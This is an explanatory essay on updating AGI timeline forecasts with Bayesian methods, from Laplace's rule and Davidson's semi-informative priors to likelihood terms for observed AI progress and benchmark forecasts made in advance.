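# Updating AGI timeline priors on evidence of progress

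## Priors that learn only from AGI's absence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. It has been a central aim of AI research since the field's founding workshop at Dartmouth in 1956, but nobody has built it yet. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive by surveying AI researchers. Others estimate how much computation AGI would take and when anyone could afford that much. Still others set aside the details of the technology and ask, statistically, how likely a field is to succeed in the next ten years if it has tried for seventy without success.

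The statistical approach is appealing mostly because it needs few opinions about how AI works. But if the only evidence in the calculation is that AGI has not arrived, each further year without it slightly lowers the estimated chance of AGI arriving the next year, whether AI systems have stood still or improved enormously. Several formal methods add evidence of progress by adjusting a starting forecast of this kind.

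### The vocabulary

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a long study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, illustrates most of the terms with a red button whose behavior was set by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, the chance is 1%. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence. Here, before the first press, it is 50% for heads and 50% for tails.

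Someone presses the button and hears nothing. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, so heads has a likelihood of 20% and tails 99%. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two likelihoods, 99/20 or about 5. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor turns even odds into about 5 to 1 for tails. The posterior is the prior updated on the evidence, here 83% for tails and 17% for heads. The chance that the next press makes a sound falls from 40.5% to about 14%.

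A hazard rate is the probability that something happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. A radioactive atom's hazard rate of decay is constant, while an old person's hazard rate of dying rises every year. A hyperprior is a set of weights over several priors or models. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weight on two models, and the probability of no AGI so far was 50% under the first and 25% under the second. Updating on AGI's absence raises the first model's weight to two-thirds.

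### Laplace's rule

The classical rule for a long run of identical results comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that every trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. For a given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of p, it is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

By the same sum, the probability of n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing this by the probability of n failures in a row, 1/(n + 1), gives the chance that the next trial fails after n failures, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore 1/(n + 2). This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the proportion of successes.

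Laplace's own example was the sunrise. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts that he took recorded history to be 1,826,213 days long and put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to one. Later writers ridiculed the figure, often without quoting what came next, where Laplace added that the number is far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons. In 1847 the logician Augustus De Morgan made the caution general, writing that probabilities based on repetition alone are "merely minima which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". Astronomy and the count of past sunrises both make another sunrise more likely. With AGI, the two kinds of evidence may conflict, because each year without AGI makes its arrival the next year seem less likely, while knowledge of what AI systems can do might make it seem more likely.

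Davidson first applies Laplace's rule to AGI without modification, treating each calendar year since 1956 as a trial. With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036. He thinks this is too high. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within the first ten. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, he points out that the same rule would have given the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing in the year after it was built. People know before any trial takes place that such probabilities are too high. The rule doesn't include that knowledge, and only failures lower its estimates, so its later forecasts are too high as well.

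### A prior with four inputs

The repair is to replace "all values of p are equally likely" with a more flexible assumption. Davidson uses the beta distribution, a family of curves whose height at p is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Laplace's assumption is the member with α = β = 1. The two parameters act like counts of successes and failures from before the first trial, hence the names virtual successes for α and virtual failures for β. The average value of p is α/(α + β), and each real failure adds one to β. After n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

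α/(α + β + n) = 1/(γ + n/α), where γ = (α + β)/α.

At n = 0 this equals 1/γ, which is therefore the probability of success on the first trial. The denominator is the sum of γ, which reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it, and n/α, which the failures have added since. Setting γ = 2 and α = 1 gives Laplace's 1/(n + 2).

A forecaster has to choose the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the regime start-time (the date from which failures count) and the definition of a trial.

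The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson chose it by comparing AGI with other undertakings. Scientific fields that set out to build an ambitious but feasible technology have a good record, and his list of 11 successes has a median completion time of 75 years. Because a list of successes is biased, he drew a conservative estimate of 1/300 from this class as well as an optimistic one of 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transformed work and society suggested an upper limit of about 1/130. Mathematicians settle about one in 170 notable open conjectures each year, though he doubts that proving a theorem closely resembles building AGI. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and picks 1/300 if he has to name one number. With yearly trials since 1956 and one virtual success, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 1.5% for a first-trial probability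 of 1/1000, 4.2% for 1/300 and 8.9% for 1/100.

The fewer virtual successes a prior assumes, the faster failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. With 0.1 virtual successes, the estimate falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers far too large a drop because that many failures was never very surprising. With ten, it falls only to 1/105. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1. That value is also easy to interpret, since a first-trial probability of 1/300 then means a 50% chance of success within the first 299 trials.

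The start-time matters less than one might expect. The natural choice is 1956. A later one is 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable. One could also argue for 5000 BC, on the ground that people have always tried to automate their work. That choice lowers the 4.2% only to about 3%, because Davidson weights ancient years by how much growth or technological progress took place in them, so the extra seven thousand years add only about 140 to 220 trials.

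The last choice is how to define a trial. The simplest definition is a calendar year. Davidson also tries a percentage increase in total research effort, which raises his central figure from 4% to 8%, and a percentage increase in computing power, which raises it to 15%. Trivial changes such as counting in months instead of years make almost no difference. A forecaster who assigns a 10% chance to AGI in the first 20 years of effort will pick a smaller first-trial probability for a month than for a year, which offsets the larger number of trials.

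His headline estimate mixes these versions. He starts with 30% weight on each of the three kinds of trial and 10% on AGI being impossible, then adjusts the weights for how well each version predicted AGI's absence. This gives about an 8% chance that AGI arrives by 2036. Cautious inputs give 1%, and aggressive inputs, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and mostly late start-times, give 18%. He concludes, against a common argument for pessimism, that decades of failure cannot by themselves justify a figure much below 5%. Within this framework, anyone with a lower estimate must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

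Davidson acknowledges that the assumption that each trial has the same chance of success is false for a technology that people build in stages. He argues that the inputs, rather than the shape of the distribution, drive the forecasts. When he modelled AGI as several achievements and kept the probability of AGI in the first hundred years fixed, the forecasts for the coming decades mostly changed by less than a factor of two. He regards the argument as incomplete. It also covers only models that are agnostic about how many achievements remain, and evidence of progress would bear on that number.

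### The rule in continuous time

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) addresses the choice of time unit in another way, for forecasters who want a quick estimate without searching for comparable cases. In its example, two seismologists have ten years of records from a region that had no earthquakes in that time, and both want the chance of another quiet decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3 from Laplace's rule. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because treating all values of p as equally likely is a different assumption when p is the chance of an earthquake in a decade than when p is the chance in a year.

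The remedy is to keep cutting time into smaller pieces, an idea that Sevilla and Erdil credit to Eric Neyman. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that M more trials fail after N failures is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). Divide T empty years into N equal slices. The next t years contain Nt/T slices of the same size, so the chance that they stay empty too is (N + 1)/(N + Nt/T + 1). As N grows without limit, this approaches

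1/(1 + t/T).

For the seismologists, with t = T, the formula gives a probability of exactly one half. Sevilla and Erdil also tried starting from a prior that seems more principled, one on the event's rate that takes the same form in every unit of time. It fails when the record contains no events, because it then gives the event no chance of ever happening. They add one virtual success to fix this and arrive at the same formula.

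In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) reaches the same result while asking why things that have lasted a long time so often go on lasting. He assumes a constant hazard rate of unknown size, with every value up to some maximum equally likely. Once T is large enough, the estimated hazard rate after T years without the event is close to 1/T, so the chance of another t years without it is again 1/(1 + t/T).

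The phrase "time-invariant" could describe two properties. Sevilla and Erdil mean that the forecast is the same whether time is measured in days, years or decades. The other property is that the underlying hazard rate stays the same from year to year. Laplace's yearly rule has a constant underlying chance, but its forecasts depend on the unit of time. The continuous rule has both properties. Ord works out a case in which forecasts do not depend on the unit even though the hazard changes, because the true hazard rate grows as a power of time and only its scale is unknown. The objection that AGI becomes likelier each year because the technology improves applies to the constant hazard, so using smaller units of time does not address it.

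Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that their virtual success makes very low rates artificially unlikely. They warn that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. They recommend better-informed priors like Davidson's for such cases, and AGI appears to be one.

### The baseline forecast

Take Davidson's central inputs for calendar years and move the date forward: a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, yearly trials since 1956, and no AGI by the end of 2026. That makes 70 failures. The chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/(300 + 70) = 1/370, or 0.27%. For the ten years from 2027 to 2036, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

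369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379.

Everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels. The chance of AGI in those ten years is 1 − 369/379 = 2.6%.

Laplace's yearly rule uses 2 instead of 300, so the chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/81, and the chance of AGI in that time is 12.3%. Under the continuous rule, with T = 70 and t = 10, the chance of ten more years without AGI is 1/(1 + 10/70) = 7/8, which leaves 12.5% for AGI. The table also shows how changing one input affects the baseline.

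| Prior | Chance of AGI in 2027 | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| Baseline, first-trial probability 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| Baseline, first-trial probability 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Baseline, half a virtual success | 0.23% | 2.2% |
| Baseline, failures counted from 2000 | 0.31% | 3.0% |
| Laplace's rule, yearly trials | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Continuous rule | 1.4% | 12.5% |

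After seventy years the unit of time hardly matters, as the last two rows show. It matters a good deal for the seismologists, whose record is only as long as the period they want to forecast. The gap between 2.6% and 12% comes from the priors' different starting assumptions about how difficult AGI is. Laplace's rule is reasonable when the record is much longer than γ, since the failures then outweigh the starting assumption. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the survival of Christianity as a plausible example. AGI's seventy-year record is short compared with a γ of 300, so the starting assumption still matters.

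The failures also favour the baseline over Laplace's rule. Before 1957, the baseline gave seventy straight failures a probability of 299/369, or 81%, and Laplace's rule gave them 1/71, or 1.4%, so the Bayes factor is about 58. Because AGI's absence was likely under the baseline, it has only slightly lowered the baseline's chance of AGI in the next ten years, from 3.2% in 1956 to 2.6% now.

### Why absence can only lower the estimate

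In all of these priors a year without AGI lowers the estimated chance per trial, and this does not depend on the beta distribution. Let m be the average value of p under someone's current beliefs, and v the variance, a measure of how uncertain they are about p. A trial fails. Each value of p had given that failure a probability of 1 − p, so each value's weight gets multiplied by 1 − p, and the new average is

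(m − m² − v)/(1 − m) = m − v/(1 − m).

The subtracted term is never negative, and it is zero only when v is zero, meaning that the person already knew p exactly. In every other case, the failure lowers the estimate. Just as the silent button made heads less likely, the failure takes the most weight from high values of p, because they had made success more likely.

The estimate of p falls with each year that passes without AGI, but p itself stays constant, so the model doesn't imply that AGI is becoming harder to reach. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a plain-language guide by a research group that studies AI trends, makes this distinction. Ord makes the same point about a radioactive substance of unknown half-life, which looks more durable the longer it survives: "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed."

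In this model, a trial either succeeds, which means AGI exists, or fails, which lowers the estimated chance of success per trial. That estimate therefore cannot rise before AGI arrives, although the chance per calendar year can rise if a trial is defined as an amount of research and research speeds up. At the end of 2020, the baseline gave AGI a 2.68% chance of arriving in the following ten years. At the end of 2026, it gives 2.64%, a figure that takes no account of what AI systems became able to do in those six years.

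### Evidence left out on purpose

Davidson intended this, and frames his question as a thought experiment. Someone goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one message a year, reporting how many people and how much computing power went into AI research and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asks what that person should believe about AGI timelines in 2021. They may use general knowledge, such as that scientific fields often reach their goals and that most experts consider AGI feasible in principle, but nothing about the methods or achievements of AI research. This excludes trends in what AI systems can do, comparisons between AI and human abilities, estimates of what fraction of the way to AGI the field has come, and AI researchers' forecasts. It even excludes the modest claim that current systems are still some way from AGI, so it will not arrive before 2023.

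He does not apply his exclusions everywhere. They also cover estimates of how much computation AGI would require, yet a quarter of the initial weight in his central estimate goes to two versions that rely on such estimates, one based on the computation in a human lifetime and the other on the computation in all of evolution.

The prior leaves out so much evidence because questions such as "what fraction of the way to AGI have we come?" are hard, and the answers depend heavily on judgment. Avoiding them gives people who disagree about the answers somewhere to start. Someone who arrives at 5% this way can then ask whether the remaining evidence points higher, lower or in no clear direction. Davidson notes that such a prior is unnecessary for predicting the next iPhone's release once the company has announced the date. It is also of little use where progress towards a goal is measurable and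 steady, as it long was for the number of transistors on a chip, because one can extrapolate directly. He grants that some people will regard evidence about how close AI is to AGI, and how fast it is approaching, as the most important there is.

He also acknowledges that the framework's forecasts for the years just after 2021 were too high, because the best AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. He suggests that a forecaster who is sure AGI will not arrive before the end of 2025 can correct for this within the framework by counting the years up to then as failures in advance. This lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remain in which AGI could arrive. Those years have since passed without AGI, so anyone who had applied the framework mechanically and kept his projections of research inputs would also have had a central estimate of 4.6% at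 the end of 2025. Counting failures early lets a forecaster express a belief that AGI is far away, but the framework has no matching step for evidence that it is close.

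## Adding a likelihood term for observed progress

Bayes' rule has a place for evidence of progress. In a constant-hazard prior, each failed trial multiplies the weight on every possible chance of success p by 1 − p. Evidence of progress, written E, adds one more factor:

posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × (1 − p)ⁿ × L(E | p).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so a forecaster multiplies the three terms for each value of p, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. L(E | p) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing E if the chance per trial is p and all n trials have failed. E can be anything the forecaster observes about AI besides AGI's absence, including a test score, a new ability or a year in which little improved.

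Dropping the last term leaves the priors that are updated only on non-arrival, and some recent work still drops it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to transform the economy. In the model, transformative AI arrives after several technical breakthroughs, and the monthly chance of a breakthrough has a beta distribution, like p in Davidson's prior. Households revise their beliefs once a year, but only by moving probability from the year just past to future years. This "passive learning" keeps the model tractable. In a possible extension, households would also learn from the number of breakthroughs they had seen.

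### Evidence that leaves the forecast unchanged

If E is equally probable for every value of p, the last term multiplies every weight by the same number, the rescaling cancels it, and the forecast doesn't change. So an achievement can be very surprising and still carry no information about AGI. In 2016 a computer program beat one of the world's best Go players, earlier than many people had expected. One forecaster might conclude only that Go is easier for machines than it looked, and think the win equally surprising whether AGI has a 1/100 or a 1/1000 chance of arriving each year. That forecaster shouldn't update, but one who thinks that a machine needs some general ability to play Go well should. They disagree about L, which the formula doesn't determine.

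Sevilla and Erdil work through an example where the likelihoods are easy to write down. Chile had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015, and then none in the seven years to 2022. If such earthquakes occur at a constant yearly rate λ, the four-year gap contributes a factor of λe^(−4λ), the one-year gap λe^(−λ) and the seven years without one e^(−7λ). Multiplying these by a prior proportional to 1/λ gives a posterior proportional to λe^(−12λ), and a 62% chance of another such earthquake in the following seven and a half years. Sevilla and Erdil chose to start the record with the 2010 earthquake, so it was certain to be included. It contributes no factor because "an event of probability 1 carries no information".

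Every year has a most impressive AI result, whatever the value of p, so a forecaster who picks it out in December learns very little from its existence. The content of the result may still be informative, but it is easy to exaggerate in hindsight how unlikely it was. One safeguard is to name the evidence in advance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, suggest that planners agree on observable triggers for reassessing their assumptions. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They write that either would require revising the assumptions behind scenarios with long timelines. This is a claim about likelihoods, since it makes sense only if such events are more probable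 when AGI is near than when it is far away.

### Updating on how difficult AGI is

The formula as written updates beliefs about p, which measures how hard AGI is to build. To see the effect on a forecast, suppose three versions of the baseline prior, with first-trial probabilities of 1/100, 1/300 and 1/1000, have equal weight in 1956. The seventy failures shift some weight towards the more pessimistic versions, because the failures were more probable under those versions. Now suppose we add evidence of progress that is ten times as probable under 1/100 as under 1/1000, and three times as probable under 1/300 as under 1/1000. These Bayes factors of 10:3:1 are only illustrative.

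| First-trial probability | Probability of 70 failures | Weight after the failures | Weight after the failures and E | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 59% | 25% | 64% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 35% | 26% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 93% | 40% | 10% | 0.9% |

Averaging the last column with weights based on the failures alone gives a 2.7% chance of AGI in the ten years from 2027. With weights that also account for E, the chance is 4.3%. E more than reverses the effect of seventy years of failure on the weights, but it raises the forecast by less than two percentage points.

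Stronger evidence of the same kind can raise the forecast to at most 5.6%, the figure given by the first version alone, because an average of three numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. Bayes factors of 100:10:1 already give 5.2%. A forecaster could go higher by adding a more optimistic version. Davidson finds it hard to justify a first-trial probability above 1/50, and a version that starts from 1/50 gives 7.8%. Even Laplace's rule, which starts from 1/2, gives only 12.3%.

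### The limit that a constant hazard sets

That calculation used E to choose between three versions of the prior but didn't update the versions themselves. Each is a probability distribution over p from 0 to 1, so one might hope to avoid the ceiling by applying the evidence to p directly. Even after seventy failures, the baseline gives some weight to every value of p, however high.

Suppose that doubling p doubles the probability of E. The likelihood is then proportional to p, so updating on E has the same effect as adding one success to the record. This raises the baseline's ten-year chance from 2.6% to 5.2%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to 7.7%. For the forecast to reach even odds, the likelihood would have to be proportional to about p²⁶, so that doubling the yearly chance of AGI would make the evidence 67 million times as probable. The forecast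 no longer has a strict ceiling, but it is hard to imagine evidence about AI strong enough to raise it to even odds.

This is because a high constant chance of AGI would make its absence so far unlikely. If AGI had had a 50% chance of arriving in each decade since 1956, the probability of seven decades without it would be 1 in 128. The next table shows the same calculation for four yearly chances. Its last column gives the weight that the baseline puts, after seventy years without AGI, on all yearly chances at least that high.

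| Constant yearly chance | Chance of AGI in ten years | Probability of no AGI in 70 years | Baseline's weight on this chance or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 49% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 18% | 24% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.8% | 6 in a billion |
| 10% | 65% | 0.06% | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |

The figure of 1 in 10¹⁷ is so small for two reasons. First, the baseline assigned a probability of only about 2 in 10¹⁴ to a yearly chance above 10% in 1956. Second, the failures since then reduced that probability by a factor of about 1,600, because a constant chance that high would almost surely have produced AGI already. The second reason alone is a problem for any constant-hazard prior. Laplace's rule, for example, started with 90% of its weight on yearly chances above 10%, but after seventy failures only about 1 in 1,800 of its weight is on them.

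A forecaster can loosen the limit by counting failures from a later date. With only five or ten failures on record, a yearly chance of 10% remains believable. But ignoring the earlier failures is justified only if AGI was much less likely in those years, so the forecaster has in effect replaced the constant hazard with one that jumps once, at a date the forecaster picked by hand.

### Updating on the arrival date

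A forecaster can also leave p out altogether. Davidson notes that the trials in his framework are optional: one can start directly from the probability that AGI arrives in each year, and treat that list of probabilities as the prior. Evidence of progress then acts on the dates themselves:

posterior(t) ∝ prior(t) × P(E | AGI arrives at t).

The last term is the probability of seeing today's evidence if AGI will arrive in year t. We can condition on a future arrival date because Bayes' rule treats it like any other unknown. Medical statisticians use the same formula to predict how long patients will live. In *Landmarking 2.0* (2021), the unknown is a patient's date of death, and the evidence is the patient's measurements so far. For each possible date, the method multiplies the ordinary probability of dying then by the probability that someone who dies then would have had those measurements.

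The simplest version for AGI compares two cases, one in which AGI arrives from 2027 to 2036 and one in which it arrives later or never. The baseline gives the first case a 2.6% chance, or odds of 10 to 369. If the progress seen so far is ten times as probable in the first case as in the second, the odds become 100 to 369 and the chance rises to 21%. A Bayes factor of 37 would make the odds about even. If the evidence is instead only a tenth as probable in the first case as in the second, the chance falls to 0.27%.

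If a forecaster divides the possible dates into more than two groups, the same evidence can lower the probability of some years and raise that of others. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives an example, though it concerns the full automation of AI research and development rather than AGI. Its forecaster had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, and lowered the probability of early automation when it did not. By then, most of the scenarios the forecaster could see for full automation before 2028 involved a large breakthrough that broke the existing trend. But the year had also strengthened the case that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, would keep growing steadily. The forecaster saw a reasonable case that this should raise the chance of automation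 by 2033, though not by enough to outweigh the reasons for lowering it.

For example, suppose some evidence is half as probable if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028 as if it arrives after 2036, but five times as probable if it arrives from 2029 to 2036. The baseline chance of AGI in the first two years then falls from 0.54% to 0.25%, while the chance for the whole decade rises from 2.6% to 10%. No constant-hazard prior can give both of these updated probabilities. Davidson notes that his framework couldn't express the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 but not before or after. He considers this a strength, a sign that the framework spreads probability fairly evenly over trials.

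### Why the two calculations differ so much

Evidence with a Bayes factor of ten took the forecast to 4.3% in one calculation and to 21% in the other. In the first calculation, the factor compares two levels of difficulty, and in the second, it compares two periods in which AGI might arrive.

With a constant hazard, evidence can change a forecast of the arrival date only by changing the estimate of p, because the date is random once p is known. If AGI has a 1/100 chance of arriving each year, it might arrive in 2030 or in 2130, and AI systems in 2026 would be the same in both cases. Learning that AGI will arrive by 2036 would therefore be only weak evidence about p. In the example with three versions, it would raise the weight on 1/100 from 25% to 52%.

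This lets us convert the evidence from one calculation into the terms of the other. The evidence with Bayes factors of 10:3:1 is only 1.6 times as probable if AGI arrives in 2027–2036 as if it doesn't, and for evidence that proved the first-trial probability to be 1/100, the ratio would be only 2.1. So anyone who assigns a Bayes factor of ten to "within ten years" is no longer using the constant-hazard model.

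There are good reasons to move beyond a model in which p is the only unknown, because it leaves out evidence about how close a project is to completion and how fast it is progressing. Most large technical projects have precursors, from which people can tell something about how near the project is to completion. Davidson says that his framework would be useless for predicting when people will colonise Mars, because anyone can rule out a colony in the near future from the lack of preparations for one. He suggests using it to predict when clear signs of a coming colony will first appear. His appendix on other evidence applies the same reasoning to AGI. He wrote that how far the shortcomings of AI systems in 2021 should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years depends on the size of the gap between those systems and AGI, how fast AI systems are improving, how steady that improvement is likely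 to be, and one's confidence in all of these judgments.

Updating on dates allows the hazard rate to change, but it does not specify how. Under the 21% forecast, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it has not arrived before then, rises from 2.2% in 2027 to 2.6% in 2036. It rises because each year without AGI rules out a date that the forecaster took seriously, which leaves the other dates in the favoured decade with a larger share of the remaining probability. Under the constant-hazard priors, by contrast, a year without AGI always lowers the estimate for the next. The 21% forecast also implies a tenfold drop in 2037, to 0.26%, but this is an artefact of the calculation, which treated 2036 and 2037 as belonging to different groups.

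A smoother set of likelihoods removes most of the drop. Suppose the evidence is ten times as probable if AGI arrives in 2027–2036 as if it arrives after 2056, five times as probable for 2037–2046, and twice as probable for 2047–2056. The chance of arrival in the first decade is then 19%, close to the figure from the two-group version. But if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, the chance for the following decade is 11%, about four times the 2.6% that version gives.

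### Where the likelihoods come from

One objection to updating on dates is that it hides the forecaster's model of AI progress inside the likelihood. To say how probable today's AI systems would be if AGI were five years away, a forecaster needs some idea of what AI systems look like five years before AGI. That requires a theory of how progress leads to AGI, which is what people disagree about. If the forecaster reports only a Bayes factor of 10, nobody else can inspect that theory. A forecaster who already believed 21% could also work backwards to find the Bayes factor that produces it.

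*Landmarking 2.0*, which applies this method in medicine, can estimate its likelihoods because many patients have already died, and statisticians can read their records backwards from death to see how the measurements usually change as it approaches. *Survival models and health sequences* (2013) recommends lining up records by time of death, in some circumstances, rather than by age or by the date a patient joined a study. This largely separates the model of how long people live from the model of what their records look like before death. The resulting hazard rate for a patient usually varies, even between appointments. A forecaster can use the same structure for AGI, combining the baseline's probabilities for each date with any account of what comes before AGI. But there are no completed records from which to estimate that account, because AGI has never arrived.

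The hidden model can also be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose researchers convince a forecaster that one slow approach to AGI is sure to succeed by 2100, unless something faster succeeds first. The forecaster rules out every date after 2100 and rescales the rest. Since the baseline gave AGI only a 16.7% chance of arriving by then, the rescaling multiplies the probability of every earlier year by six, and the chance for 2027–2036 rises from 2.6% to 15.8%. But the discovery gave no reason to expect a faster approach to work, so the chance for the next decade should stay roughly the same, and most of the probability taken from after 2100 should go to the last years before it. Bayes' rule gives this answer if the likelihoods are right, because the discovery is much more probable if AGI arrives in the 2090s than if it arrives in the 2030s. By rescaling every date equally, the forecaster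 implicitly assumed that the discovery was equally probable in both cases.

In defence of the method, people can often judge likelihoods without being able to state a model. A doctor may correctly recognise, without an equation, that a patient looks much more like someone with weeks to live than like someone with years. A forecaster may similarly judge that AI systems of a certain kind would be very surprising fifty years before AGI and unsurprising ten years before it. The Redwood Research forecaster was making judgments of this sort. Updating on difficulty also needs a theory, to supply L(E | p), and that theory is, if anything, harder to provide. The model contains nothing that connects p with what AI systems can do before AGI, so it gives no way to work out how a yearly chance of 1/100 rather than 1/1000 should have affected the test scores of 2026.

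AI forecasters provide some evidence on how well such direct judgments work. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a system in which a language model searches the web for evidence about a yes-or-no question and revises its probability after each search. He compared this with an explicit use of Bayes' rule on the same evidence. In the explicit version, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be if the answer were yes and, separately, if it were no. The ratio of the two ratings, after a small correction to avoid dividing by zero, served as the Bayes factor.

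The explicit version did worse than letting the model judge the probability itself. On a set of 80 questions, using a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, the starting probabilities alone scored 63.1. The best explicit version scored 65.7, and the model's own judgment scored 70.4. Asking the model for the Bayes factor in a single step, without rating the two cases separately, worked worse still and often moved the probability in the wrong direction.

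Murphy also had to shrink the Bayes factors a great deal, because search results overlap and multiplying their Bayes factors counts some information several times. He raised each factor to a power below 1. The best explicit version used a power of 0.35, which turns a Bayes factor of 10 into 2.2. When the model rated each set of results without considering what it had already found, the best power was 0.05, which is close to ignoring the evidence. Murphy chose these powers on the same 80 questions he used for scoring, which should have favored the explicit versions, but they still performed worse.

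These results come from AI models answering questions that mostly resolved within months, so they don't show how well a person can judge evidence about AGI. But evidence of AI progress overlaps at least as much as search results do, since one better model may set records on a dozen tests at once. Suppose a forecaster finds three pieces of evidence, gives each a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of AGI within ten years, and multiplies them. The combined factor of 27 raises the baseline from 2.6% to 42%. Raising 27 to Murphy's power of 0.35 reduces the combined factor to 3.2 and the forecast to 7.9%. The right discount for AGI is unknown, and choosing it requires another judgment about how the pieces of evidence are related.

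If the model in his results did better by judging the probability directly, a forecaster might also do better to name a probability of AGI by 2036 and skip the likelihoods. But then two people could no longer see whether they disagree about the starting point or about the evidence, which is the main advantage of starting from a prior. To keep that advantage without relying on a bare Bayes factor, a forecaster has to write down the hidden model by stating how the hazard rate depends on something measurable and deriving the likelihoods from that.

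## How strongly scaling results and benchmark gains count

The Bayes factor for AI progress is the probability of the observed gains if AGI is near, divided by their probability if it is far away. Forecasters can easily overlook the second probability. Suppose a forecaster considers a year of rapid gains 90% likely if AGI will arrive in 2027–2036 and 60% likely if it won't. The Bayes factor is 1.5, which raises the baseline probability of AGI in that decade from 2.6% to only 3.9%. If the second probability were 9%, the same gains would raise the baseline to 21%.

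The first probability can be at most 100%, so the Bayes factor can be at most 1 divided by the second. Gains with a 60% chance of happening anyway can't have a Bayes factor above 1.7.

The first probability is always partly a guess, because there are no records of what precedes AGI. The second is easier to estimate, because many people who thought AGI was far away made written predictions, before the results came in, of how AI systems would score on standard tests, or benchmarks.

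### Forecasts recorded in advance

The probability someone gave a result beforehand is an average over two cases, AGI near and AGI far. If that person thought AGI was almost certainly far away, this average is close to the probability they would give the result in the far case alone. The Forecasting Research Institute collected many such probabilities in a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, made up of experts in fields such as AI and "superforecasters", people with strong records on general forecasting questions. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%.

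The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities both groups assigned to four AI results. MATH contains competition math problems, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. The last two columns show the maximum Bayes factor if the forecast is used as the second number.

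| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ceiling, superforecasters | Ceiling, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 10.8 | 4.7 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 13.9 | 4.0 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 43 | 11.6 |

The actual Bayes factors should be lower, because none of these results was certain even if AGI was near. If a gold medal by 2025 had a 20% chance in that case, the superforecasters' figure implies a factor of about 9 instead of 43.

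The experts' recorded forecast needs a correction because they took AGI by 2030 more seriously. Suppose someone gave AGI by 2030 a 9% chance and IMO gold an 8.6% chance, and thought gold 50% likely if AGI was that close. The possibility of AGI by 2030 then accounts for 4.5 of the 8.6 percentage points, so this person must have thought gold only 4.5% likely otherwise. Dividing 50% by 4.5% gives a Bayes factor of about 11.

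A low forecast can also reflect ignorance of AI research. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compared several groups' predictions in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. They had not anticipated Minerva, a model that raised the record from 7% to 50% in the summer of 2022. Steinhardt thinks the experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time. If so, the superforecasters were surprised partly because they hadn't followed the field closely enough, and their 9.3% is too low for anyone who followed it more closely.

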